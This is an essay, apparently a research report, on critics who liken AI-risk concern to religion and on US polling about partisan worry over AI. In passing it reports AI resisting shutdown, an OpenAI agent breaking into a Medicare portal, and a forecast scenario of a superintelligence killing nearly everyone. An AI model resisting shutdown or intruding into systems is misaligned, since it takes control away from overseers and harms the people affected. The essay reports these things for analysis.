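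Gebru and Torres also think that talk of extinction can help companies escape blame for the unsafe products they already sell, by letting them present themselves as humanity's guardians. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a short statement from the research institute Gebru founded, says the movement uses the language of "safety" in this way. Gebru and Torres argue that researchers should build systems with a defined purpose, because engineers can't properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

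Torres goes further and wants people to stop the AGI project as urgently as they would stop an asteroid. Torres told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the AGI race would eliminate the human species. Torres, one of the leading proponents of the religion comparison, therefore shares the fear of extinction and disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about what would be worth building afterwards.

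Neither Gebru nor Torres sells AI, but both have a stake in the argument. Gebru's field competes with AI safety for attention and money. Torres grew up in an evangelical family, lost that faith, and found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". They now call themself an "ardent apostate" from the movement. That history gives Torres inside knowledge, but it may also make them quick to see the movement as a religion.

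### Objections to TESCREAL

Brennan, who belongs to the rationalist community, accepts part of the thesis. Andreessen and Yudkowsky do share assumptions that would surprise an outsider, such as that AI will largely decide humanity's future and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars. Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech. "Liberal democracy" would be a useful name for what they share, but it would be a mistake to conclude that Democrats hold Republican beliefs. Brennan thinks Torres makes that mistake by treating anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as a believer in the rest. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism.

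Brennan also told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make them immortal. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that Andreessen and Yudkowsky both believe the future will get very strange very quickly. But it strengthens the case against the bundle, because if Andreessen expects AI to matter only about as much as the internet, he isn't expecting an apocalypse of any kind.

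Brennan points out that atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. If working together for a better world makes a community religious, Brennan is "all for religion". Brennan answers the part of Torres's charge about meaning and purpose, but not the part about immortality and resurrection, which wouldn't apply to most charities.

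The two also disagree about what longtermists would do to people alive today. Torres asks what someone protecting a future paradise would refuse to do. Brennan answers that people concerned about AI generally expect the danger within decades, so they don't need trillions of future lives to justify worrying about it. Brennan compares this with climate change, which the longtermist philosopher Toby Ord gives a one in a thousand chance of causing human extinction. Brennan argues that someone who cared only about the distant future should take even that chance very seriously, perhaps enough to consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for such a ban because they think AI is more dangerous. Brennan concludes that the real dispute with Torres is over facts, which the label "secular religion" doesn't help settle.

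Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the thesis is "highly polemical" and leaves out the many strands of AI history that don't fit it. He blamed the lack of serious scholarly engagement on Gebru and Torres, who he said use social media to attack people who disagree with them. Torres replied that the concept is new and increasingly used, and that the movement deserves some anger.

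Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion at the University of Wisconsin, has objected to the argument from ancestry. In *Beginning the intelligence age* (The Immanent Frame, the Social Science Research Council's forum on religion, August 2026), she says that Gebru and Torres use links between eugenicists and AI subcultures to predict that AI utopias will end in similar horrors. But early twentieth-century eugenics was ordinary science, and its influence is so widespread that a connection to it doesn't set any one group apart. Statistics, for example, developed alongside it. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the idea of regression, and nobody refuses to use regression for that reason.

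Van Geuns still finds "secular religion" a useful term. In 1904 Galton hoped that eugenics would become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future", meaning that science should take over religion's authority in politics and family life. She thinks Altman, Andreessen and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announce the same handover in their manifestos, where human society is the scaffolding for an age of machine intelligence. But she also thinks that people who try to rescue others from delusion usually obscure more than they reveal, and she calls "secular religion" a guidepost and "not a gotcha". Her religious material comes almost entirely from people announcing a golden age, so it is weak evidence about people who fear AI.

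The thesis describes the history of the AI companies much better than it describes the many Americans who now tell pollsters they are worried. Altman has said that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI, and Anthropic's early backers included people from effective altruism.

### Prophets with something to sell

Torres mostly describes sincere believers, while James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, focuses on who profits from the belief. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema magazine, he calls the heads of AI companies the "loudest prophets of superintelligence" because they warn about the systems they are building. He argues that these warnings make them look indispensable. If only a responsible company can save humanity from AGI, then by this reasoning that company needs enormous sums of money and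 should not have to wait for voters to deliberate.

O'Sullivan's main example is OpenAI. In November 2023 its board fired Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees who had joined to save humanity threatened to leave unless he came back, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them all. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that OpenAI put its business ahead of its mission as soon as the two conflicted.

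He uses religious language throughout the essay. He says executives talk "like mystics", and he compares the rationalists' writing on superintelligence to medieval theology because he finds it brilliant and intricate but cut off from how engineers build AI. He grants that this writing clarified questions about control that later helped policymakers. He also cites the field's long record of missed dates, an argument that has weakened as systems have improved.

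The account explains executives better than it explains people who gave up their jobs. As Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* notes, Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger, and the latest wave of alarm began when a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic. The essay is unsympathetic to them, and says the public treated Stephen Hawking's "regular prophecies" about AI with "guru-like gravitas". But it suggests that the industry has come to believe its own myth, which differs from O'Sullivan's accusation because people who believe the myth aren't using it as a trick.

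O'Sullivan's claim that the prophets' role requires minimal regulation is also hard to reconcile with his own examples, which are governments that responded to their warnings by regulating. The strongest requirements in President Biden's executive order on AI made companies training the largest models share technical information with the government. O'Sullivan could answer that rules about hypothetical future systems burden a company less than rules about how it treats workers today. That may be true, but then the warnings would produce the wrong regulation, which is a weaker claim than that they prevent it.

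O'Sullivan has no evident commercial interest in AI. He wants workers to share in decisions about the software that manages them, citizens' assemblies with real power over uses such as facial recognition, and public or cooperative ownership of key computing resources. He also suggests two measures that many of the people he likens to medieval theologians have long asked for: developers could have to show that a system is safe before deploying it, and treaties could limit the most dangerous research.

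### The pro-technology right

Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI companies, made the best-known version of the charge on the other side. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he compared people who sincerely feared AI to the Baptists who supported Prohibition out of conviction, and described some of them as a cult in the tradition of earlier apocalyptic movements. He compared executives who wanted regulations that would keep out smaller rivals to the bootleggers who made money from the ban. He objected that the fear produced no testable hypothesis, and he wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could.

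Andreessen's pairing of believers with profiteers is close to the left's. Torres describes the believers and O'Sullivan the profiteers, although O'Sullivan's profiteers want to escape regulation and Andreessen's want to write it. Andreessen's own writing also makes him an awkward judge of what sounds religious. As van Geuns observes, a manifesto Andreessen published later in 2023 reads like a creed, with lines beginning "we believe in", and it states a belief in evolution twice.

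His accusation became more serious in April 2026, when a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home. Religion News Service reports that the suspect feared human extinction from AI and cited Yudkowsky as an influence, and that his parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. The same day, Andreessen wrote on X that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult bear moral and legal responsibility" for their followers' violence, and attached a photograph of Charles Manson. But Manson ordered his followers to kill, while safety advocates, including Yudkowsky, overwhelmingly denounced the attack. Yudkowsky said that only law could prevent extinction. One violent sympathiser doesn't make the movement a cult, just as violence by some supporters doesn't make the anti-abortion and environmental movements cults.

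In September 2026 Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, made this charge to a large conservative audience in an interview with Fox News. He said effective altruism was the dominant culture of Silicon Valley's AI laboratories and called it "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult", as quoted by the conservative website Townhall (2026). Sankar contrasted two visions of AI. In one, which he called the obsession of the effective altruists, people try to create a "machine god". In the other, they use AI to create jobs and American prosperity.

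As evidence, Sankar said that the predictions go back to the early 2000s, long before today's systems, and have no basis in technical reality. The date is about right, since Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, but it does little to support Sankar's argument. Forecasters in 2000 couldn't have drawn on experiments with modern AI, but researchers have since found some of the behaviour those forecasters warned about, such as resistance to shutdown.

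Palantir, Sankar's employer, sells AI-based software to the US military, other government agencies and companies, so the vision he prefers is a fair description of its business. A public that fears AI, or a law that restricts it, could cost Palantir money. That is a reason to check his claims, as it is with Altman's warnings, but it doesn't show that they are false.

Townhall also changed who Sankar was criticizing. His quoted remarks are about researchers inside the AI companies, but the article presents him as describing "the emerging anti-AI movement", most of whose members have never worked at an AI lab. The article then uses the interview to support a policy position that doesn't appear in his quoted remarks. It says that fraud, deepfakes, privacy abuses and biased outputs are real problems, that existing law can often deal with them, and that Congress should not build a "permanent regulatory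 empire" on speculation.

People in AI safety see this as a tactic. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #189*, an issue of his weekly newsletter on AI, in October 2026 that opponents were attacking everyone linked to AI safety, especially effective altruists, to try to create negative polarisation, which means turning people against an idea by tying it to a group they dislike. Sankar spent more of his quoted remarks on who holds the belief than on what is wrong with it, though a television interview can't show whether he had that motive.

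Critics can use religious language and still treat AI as dangerous. Writing after an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare portal, Korman (2026) argues in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that the laboratories neglect ordinary security because they are fixated on a coming machine god. He sees this fixation as a distraction from a real and mundane threat.

### Thiel and the Antichrist

Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, takes religion more seriously than any of these critics. In a series of lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, which reached the press through leaked recordings, he interpreted modern politics through the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian belief rules the world before its end. He argued that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering peace and safety in return for obedience. Thiel said this figure might have been a mad scientist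 a few centuries ago but today would be someone who wants to stop science. He described Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's foot soldiers.

Sankar and Andreessen say that people who fear AI have a religion and are therefore irrational. Thiel, in his lectures, treats Christianity as true, or at least as the best guide available, and casts people who want to restrain technology as its opponents. He fears a world government with the power to halt research. He argues from scripture and history and makes no claim about how AI systems behave, so experiments on those systems can't be evidence for or against his argument. If the Antichrist offers safety, as in Thiel's account, then any offer of safety looks suspicious, including a sensible one.

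Thiel has a large financial interest in AI through Palantir and his other investments. He was also an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, so he once funded some of the people in the safety movement he now criticizes. Other Christians can easily turn the accusation against him. Woodhouse suggests in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* that the novelist Paul Kingsnorth would probably say Thiel and his fellow venture capitalists are the ones unleashing demonic forces on the world.

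Some religious conservatives treat the fear of AI as a spiritual mistake without invoking the Antichrist. The Blaze's *The doomer delusion* (2026) compares people who predict extinction to Richard Dawkins, the atheist biologist who suggested that the AI model he talks to is conscious. The columnist thinks both attribute qualities to machines that machines don't have, and recommends "spiritual sanity, not policy panic". An atheist could agree that Dawkins was fooled but would be unlikely to want a spiritual remedy.

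### Pinker and secular liberals

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has argued against AI doomsday scenarios since at least 2018, but he is much less hostile to effective altruism than Sankar, who considers it a cult. Pinker seems a likely person to call AI risk concern a religion, since he is an atheist and has written a long book defending reason and science. In September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote a forecast called "AI 2027", challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined and repeated his view that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous". But he also said that he admired Alexander, shared his commitment to rationality and effective altruism in "their original, lower-case versions", and wanted to attack ideas rather than people.

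Pinker then wrote a much longer essay in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It opens with the ending of "AI 2027", in which a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker quotes Alexander's estimates that the chance of extinction from AI is between one in five and one in three, and jokes that this makes it likelier than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. He calls the forecast an "AI doomsday", but the opening does not compare the people who believe it to members of a religion.

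Accounts of the rest of the quarrel don't mention the comparison to religion either. In Robbins's (2026) satirical summary of both men's arguments, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker describes intelligence as a mechanism, "not an elixir", and dismisses Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points". Even Alexander, who accused Pinker on X of making every dirty attack he could think of, listed insults about paranoia, maleness and "unconventional lifestyles" but none about faith. These accounts show that Pinker can argue at length without the comparison, though he may have made it elsewhere.

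Pinker comes closest to calling AI risk concern a religion when he criticizes how people imagine superintelligence. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* quotes his objection that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise from animals through humans to "perfect omniscience". For Pinker, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* includes an email exchange in which Pinker uses the related image of a magical potion. Although omniscience is a theological idea and a potion is a magical one, in both cases he is objecting to a concept of intelligence, and he could be right about it even if everyone who held it were calm.

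Alexander answers that his argument doesn't require AI to be omniscient. He argues that each generation of AI models has been better than the last at nearly everything, including tasks nobody trained it for, and that an OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. If that continues, he concludes, AI will surpass human ability without becoming a god. This addresses the charge that his argument requires magic, but leaves open whether a machine that surpasses people would also be able and inclined to kill them.

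Pinker is a professor with no evident commercial interest in AI. By Robbins's account, he and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and want regulation, and Pinker's safeguards include making companies liable for harm. His older worry is that alarm makes people give up. In a passage from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, reproduced in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, he complains about the "drumbeat of doom". He cites a 2013 survey in which most of those who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love.

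The religious comparison also appears in the liberal press, in a softer form. A New York Times essay from September 2026, which Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* relays in Romanian, places Coxon in a line of heralds of the apocalypse that perhaps begins with Thunberg. The essay says that even a speaker who only wants to prevent a disaster starts to look like a prophet once he extends a rising trend line and calls it humanity's possible fate. It also says that some of these panics will prove more far-sighted than others. It criticizes this style of warning about climate change and Covid as well as AI.

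### Where the left and right versions meet

Both sides say that a small group with strange beliefs, which they identify with effective altruism, has captured the AI companies. Both describe a quest for a "machine-god," Gebru and Torres in writing and Sankar later on Fox News. Both also tell people to pay attention to present harms, and O'Sullivan and Townhall both list privacy and bias among them. But the two sides disagree about what to do.

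| | Left | Pro-technology right |
|---|---|---|
| Who believes | Enthusiasts and doomers alike, including Andreessen and Thiel | Effective altruists, safety researchers and activists |
| Who profits | AI companies and their investors | Large companies that want rules to keep out rivals |
| What the belief threatens | Workers, minorities and democratic control; for Torres, human survival | Prosperity and innovation; for Thiel, freedom from a world government |
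| Remedy | Limits on AGI and more public control over AI | Faster development and few new laws |

Left-wing and right-wing critics also differ over climate change. In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, Schliesser (2026) describes fear of global warming and fear of AI as two apocalyptic sensibilities among scientifically literate people. Fear of global warming has acquired a left-of-centre reputation in many countries and fear of AI a right-libertarian one, though he doubts that this has fully solidified. A left-wing critic can therefore treat AI doom as the other side's superstition without questioning climate science. Right-wing critics often apply the religious comparison to both fears. Thiel groups Thunberg with Yudkowsky, and Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists global warming with nuclear war and AI among the technological apocalypses people have predicted,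 though it calls the parallel with Christian movements weak because those movements expected a permanent utopia. A liberal who accepts this broader comparison has to explain why it doesn't also count against the climate movement.

The two versions also can't be combined as evidence against AI risk concern, because they disagree about the risk. Sankar says that predictions of extinction have no technical basis, while Torres expects AGI to end the human species and wants to stop anyone from building it.

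## Do liberals in the general public see AI risk concern as religious?

The critics who call AI risk concern a religion are mostly writers, academics and executives, and their essays and interviews can't show how many ordinary liberals agree with them. The idea that the comparison costs AI safety liberal support is a hypothesis made up of three claims:

1. Liberals perceive AI risk concern as religious.
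2. They take it less seriously for that reason.
3. Describing the risk differently would remove that impression and make them more likely to accept it.

If any of the three is false, rewording a speech to sound less religious won't win over liberals for the reason the hypothesis gives. Even if all three are true, the effect could be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of liberals find the concern religious, a third of those discount it for that reason, and better wording wins over half of that third. The gain is 0.15 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 2.5% of liberals. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small would need roughly 6,000 liberals in each of two groups, far more people than most polls survey in total.

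### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

No one appears to have published a poll or experiment on whether Americans see worry about an AI catastrophe as religious. Pollsters instead ask whether AI will destroy humanity and what the government should do about AI.

The nearest evidence is the 2023 study in which Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 American adults to explain their view of the statement on extinction risk. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 342 disagreed with the statement. One researcher sorted their written explanations into themes, and another reviewed the sorting. An answer could count towards several themes.

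| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't intelligent, conscious or independent enough | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Religion isn't on the list. The last row covers an objection that only two people made, so the researchers would probably have added a row if even a handful of respondents had called the statement a cult belief. A few of the published comments come close to that. One person dismissed "catastrophic fairy tales without scientific basis". Another made the argument from failed prophecies without mentioning religion, recalling a paper they wrote in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years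 later".

This is decent evidence that few people volunteered the comparison in 2023, but weaker evidence that few would agree with it. The statement is one dry sentence, and a talk about godlike machines might have drawn different comments. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that people don't always know why they reject an idea. The sample was also young (about half of those who disagreed were 30 or under), and the researchers did not weight it to match the population. The study predates the louder accusations of 2026.

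Rethink Priorities published no breakdown by party, so the study can't isolate liberals, but it did find differences by age. Among people who disagreed, 43.3% of younger respondents said other priorities mattered more, compared with 27.8% of older ones (p = 0.0027). Many of these answers named climate change or other progressive causes. One respondent thought "earth literally being on fire" was much more important. Older people who disagreed were somewhat more likely to say that AI would not cause extinction (28.4% versus 19.1%), though that difference was barely statistically significant. The researchers had not planned these comparisons and wanted larger studies to confirm them.

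Climate change therefore seems to explain any resistance liberals felt in 2023 better than religion does. When Rethink Priorities posted the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argued that leaving climate change out of the statement had made it feel right-wing. Another guessed that including it would have annoyed both conservatives who dislike the subject and people on the left who would think it trivialised climate change, but said nobody knew which effect was larger.

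A broader study of how people talk about AI didn't identify religion as a main theme either. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They identified three main debates: how people create AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and how people should use it, especially whether to slow down. But AI professionals are not typical liberals, and the categories are broad enough that the religion comparison could be part of the debate about slowing down.

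### Religion, science fiction, marketing or low priority

People who dismiss a warning about AI may have different objections. Calling the warning a religion implies that the speaker sincerely believes it but has poor grounds. Calling it marketing implies that the speaker is exaggerating to sell something and may not believe it. Calling it science fiction implies that the scenario is unrealistic, whoever describes it. Someone who gives it low priority may accept the whole forecast and still care more about rent or the climate.

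*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 26% of adults in Politico's September 2026 poll thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. That figure covers all adults, so it doesn't show whether liberals are more suspicious than other adults. It also concerns warnings from the industry, and people may judge a retired scientist's warnings differently.

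People, including liberals, can distrust the AI industry and still worry about AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Since the two figures add up to 147%, at least 47% of Americans must hold both views.

Only about ten of the 342 people in the 2023 study mentioned science fiction. This surprised a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, who said that people in the movement often worried about sounding like science fiction when they talked about AI. David Moss, who wrote up the study, cautioned that the share of people giving each reason doesn't measure how many find extinction implausible, because people chose which reasons to give. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, 13% put the chance of extinction from AI at zero.

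Films can also make the danger easier to grasp. In Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, a Minnesota truck driver brings up *The Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and says "people relate to that". He is not dismissing the risk, though his main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks.

Some people may not mention AI risk because they are embarrassed. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI and 58% climate change. When YouGov gave Britons a list of causes in 2023, about 17% picked AI, although only 38% picked climate change. People may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or they may think of it but fear looking silly. If they fear looking silly, AI risk carries some stigma,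 but the survey can't show whether they worry about seeming cultish or seeming too influenced by films.

There is better evidence that people give AI risk low priority. Low priority was the most common objection in 2023, and in the 2026 poll that Jain presented, few voters ranked AI as a top issue, even among those who expected extinction. Since those voters already accept the forecast, making it sound less religious would not give them a reason to put it ahead of the cost of living.

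### Do liberals discount the concern because it seems religious?

The share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points between 2023 and 2026, as the YouGov figures in the opening section showed, even as critics kept comparing AI risk concern to religion. The comparison may still have put some liberals off, because concern might have risen even further without it. But the rise suggests that any such effect was small compared with whatever was making liberals more worried.

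Climate change is a rough precedent. The novelist Michael Crichton called environmentalism a religion in a 2003 speech, and other conservatives have said the same since, but liberals did not stop worrying about global warming. Who makes the comparison may matter more than the comparison itself. A liberal who hears a Palantir executive on Fox News call AI risk concern a doomsday cult may become more sympathetic to that concern, especially since President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Hearing the same words from a left-wing academic could make that person less sympathetic. Many liberals are also religious, and may not think that resembling a religion is a fault.

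A poll could show that liberals who see concern about AI risk as religious are also less worried, but only a randomised experiment could show whether the label changes anyone's mind. People who already think the danger is absurd may call the concern a religion as an insult, in which case their disbelief came before the label.

### Would different wording help?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children were the most compelling and existential risk the least in every demographic group. This does not clearly support the hypothesis, even though extinction is the most religious-sounding of these themes, because the messages emphasized different risks (emphasis framing) instead of describing the same risk in different words. Someone who is moved by a warning about unemployment has not come to accept that AI might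 kill everyone.

The paper also gives other explanations for the result: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. A message about extinction could do badly for these reasons even among people who have never thought of it as religious.

A proper test would keep the forecast the same and change only the language. One group of liberals would read that AI might wipe out humanity in a text full of references to prophets, the apocalypse and salvation, and another would read the same forecast in plain words. Both groups would rate how religious the text seemed and how likely they thought the outcome was. If the plain version seemed less religious but no more convincing, the religious impression was not what made readers doubt the forecast. If the plain version was more convincing, its calmer tone might still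 be the reason, so researchers would need a third version that was as dramatic as the first but not religious.

### Do religious people worry more?

The little evidence on the wider public suggests that, if anything, religious people are more concerned about AI risk than nonreligious people. We would expect the reverse if the concern gave people without a religion something to believe in, as the phrase "secular religion" suggests. The readers of LessWrong fit that explanation, since most of them are not religious.

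The Messenger reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023 in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity. 32% of evangelical Christians strongly agreed, compared with 24% of other Christians. The difference may reflect politics more than faith, since white evangelicals vote heavily Republican and Trump voters in the same poll were more worried than Biden voters. The article gives no figure for people without a religion, who would be the most useful comparison.

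In an American Bible Society survey of 2,506 adults in January 2024, people who engaged closely with the Bible scored 2.5 out of 5 for optimism about AI's benefits, compared with 2.8 for all adults (The Christian Post, *Practicing Christians, Scripture engaged more skeptical of AI than general public*, 2024). The gap is small, and a person can doubt AI's benefits without expecting it to end the world.

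Religious pollsters have since asked mostly about AI's effect on faith. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a September 2025 survey of 1,200 Americans who attended Protestant services at least monthly. Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity* reports that 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, including 67% of those with evangelical beliefs and 55% of those without. Churchgoers who dislike chatbot-written sermons would count as concerned even if they had never thought about superintelligence. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* describes surveys from late 2025 in which most practising Christians and pastors worried about AI replacing God but used AI anyway.

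Other results don't fit the idea that faith makes people wary of AI. In an April 2026 poll covered in Fox News' *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026), 52% of Catholic voters viewed AI favourably, while 54% of all voters viewed it unfavourably. Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* finds that people of faith are not alone in seeing both great opportunity and great risk in AI. About 20% of millennials held that view, compared with 2% of baby boomers, so age may matter as much as religion.

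Religious belief may also relate differently to views on AI depending on what people know about AI or have invested in it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* examined attitudes toward AI that has experiences of its own. More religious members of the public were more likely to support regulating or banning such systems, while more religious AI researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage them.

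None of these later polls breaks down fear of extinction by religion, so the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos result is still the closest measure. That poll was taken before liberals became more worried than conservatives. If party explained the evangelicals' extra worry, it may since have disappeared.

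## How do liberals and conservatives differ in their worry about AI?

Conservatives were once slightly warier of AI than liberals. By September 2026, liberals were more worried on most questions, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what pollsters ask. Voters on the left and right are equally likely to think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, while Democrats and Republicans are more than twenty points apart on whether AI is developing too fast.

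### From 2021 to 2026

In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) surveyed 400 users of MTurk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants read a short introduction to AI, which mentioned job losses and the possibility that AI might become more intelligent than humans and hurt them. They then rated, from 0 to 100, their comfort with relying on AI to diagnose diseases, to drive cars and in general. More socially conservative people were less comfortable in all three cases. The link was strongest for driverless cars. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and education, people one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more conservative than average were about a fifth of a standard deviation less comfortable with them.

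Castelo and Ward attribute conservatives' greater discomfort with AI to perceived risk. Conservatives rated AI diagnosis and driverless cars as riskier than liberals did, and when the researchers controlled for those ratings, the link between conservatism and discomfort almost disappeared. In a later study, the difference appeared for tasks where a mistake would be serious but not for trivial ones. They connect these results to earlier findings that conservatives react more strongly to threats.

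The effect was small, with conservatism alone accounting for 1% to 4% of the variation in comfort. People may also have called AI risky because they already disliked it, and a questionnaire that measures both at once can't rule that out. The study also asked about particular uses of AI and set aside hypothetical systems with human-like abilities in every field. Many people would refuse to ride in a driverless car but don't believe that AI threatens humanity.

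In 2023, conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals that AI threatened humanity. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that May, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 were worried about this, compared with 60% of Biden voters, according to The Messenger. The gap was smaller in an August YouGov poll of registered voters, in which 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race.

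Democrats' and Republicans' levels of concern were also close throughout 2025. In April, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), Pew Research Center reported on a survey of 5,023 adults from 9 to 15 June, in which 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew noted that Republicans had been the more concerned party on that question from 2021 until then. In October, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society, for *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, and 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans picked one of the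 two highest ratings.

Worry about AI has risen more among liberals than among voters overall. A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 found that 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. The increase was 13 points among liberals and 10 among Democrats.

A much wider gap appeared in late September 2026, when 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, that AI was developing too fast. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* gives the figure for all adults as 64%. Less than four months earlier, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans had told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. Taken at face value, the gap grew from 5 points to 22, mostly because Republicans became less worried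 about the pace.

That comparison needs some caution because about one in eight people in the YouGov poll gave no opinion on the pace, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked an answer. Pollsters also recruit and weight their samples differently. Some of the 17-point change is probably real, but these two polls alone aren't enough to tell how much.

The overall account of 2021 to 2026 has the same problem, because it combines questions about driverless cars, daily life and human survival. However, Pew, Fox News and YouGov have each repeated their own questions, and in all three series liberals or Democrats became more worried relative to other Americans. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that conservatives fear AI more because they are more sensitive to threats. If a fixed temperament determined who worried more, conservatives should have remained more worried as the warnings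 grew louder. Something else must now matter more, perhaps party leaders, the news or the technology itself.

### How the gap changes with the question

Democrats and Republicans differed more over regulating AI than over whether its effects would be bad, according to the Annenberg survey of February and March 2026, in which the same 1,330 people answered every question. Among Democrats, 45% expected AI's effect on the country over the next ten years to be negative, compared with 38% of Republicans, a difference small enough to be chance. But 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points.

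Only 7% of Republicans said the government had done too much to regulate AI, while 38% thought it had done about the right amount. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked again in June and July, the share saying "too little" had risen to 80% among Democrats and 58% among Republicans. Those increases could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that Republicans were turning against regulation.

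The partisan gap was much larger on another question in the spring survey, which named politicians. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. Annenberg presents this 65-point gap as a sign of relatively low polarisation because it was the smallest among the eight issues tested. Immigration, inflation and the economy had gaps of 75 or 76 points. The comparison between issues is fair, but the question is nearly useless as a measure of opinion about AI because most people who answer it are saying which candidate they like.

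Eichen and colleagues also found a sizeable gap on regulation in April 2025, when 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. But they describe the parties as "of one mind", partly because party made no significant difference once they controlled for ideology, race, education and other traits. Controlling for ideology removes much of what separates the parties, because it amounts to comparing a liberal Democrat with a liberal Republican, and there are not many liberal Republicans. Majority support for strict regulation in both parties is an important finding, but the parties were still 12 points apart.

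Voters on the left are more likely than voters on the right to worry about AI without being sure of doom, but near-certainty is equally common on both sides. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 17% of each side said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 26% of the left and 17% of the right saw a "significant" risk, according to Blaze Media, and 29% of the left and 27% of the right saw a "moderate" one. Together, 72% of the left and 61% of the right saw at least a moderate risk.

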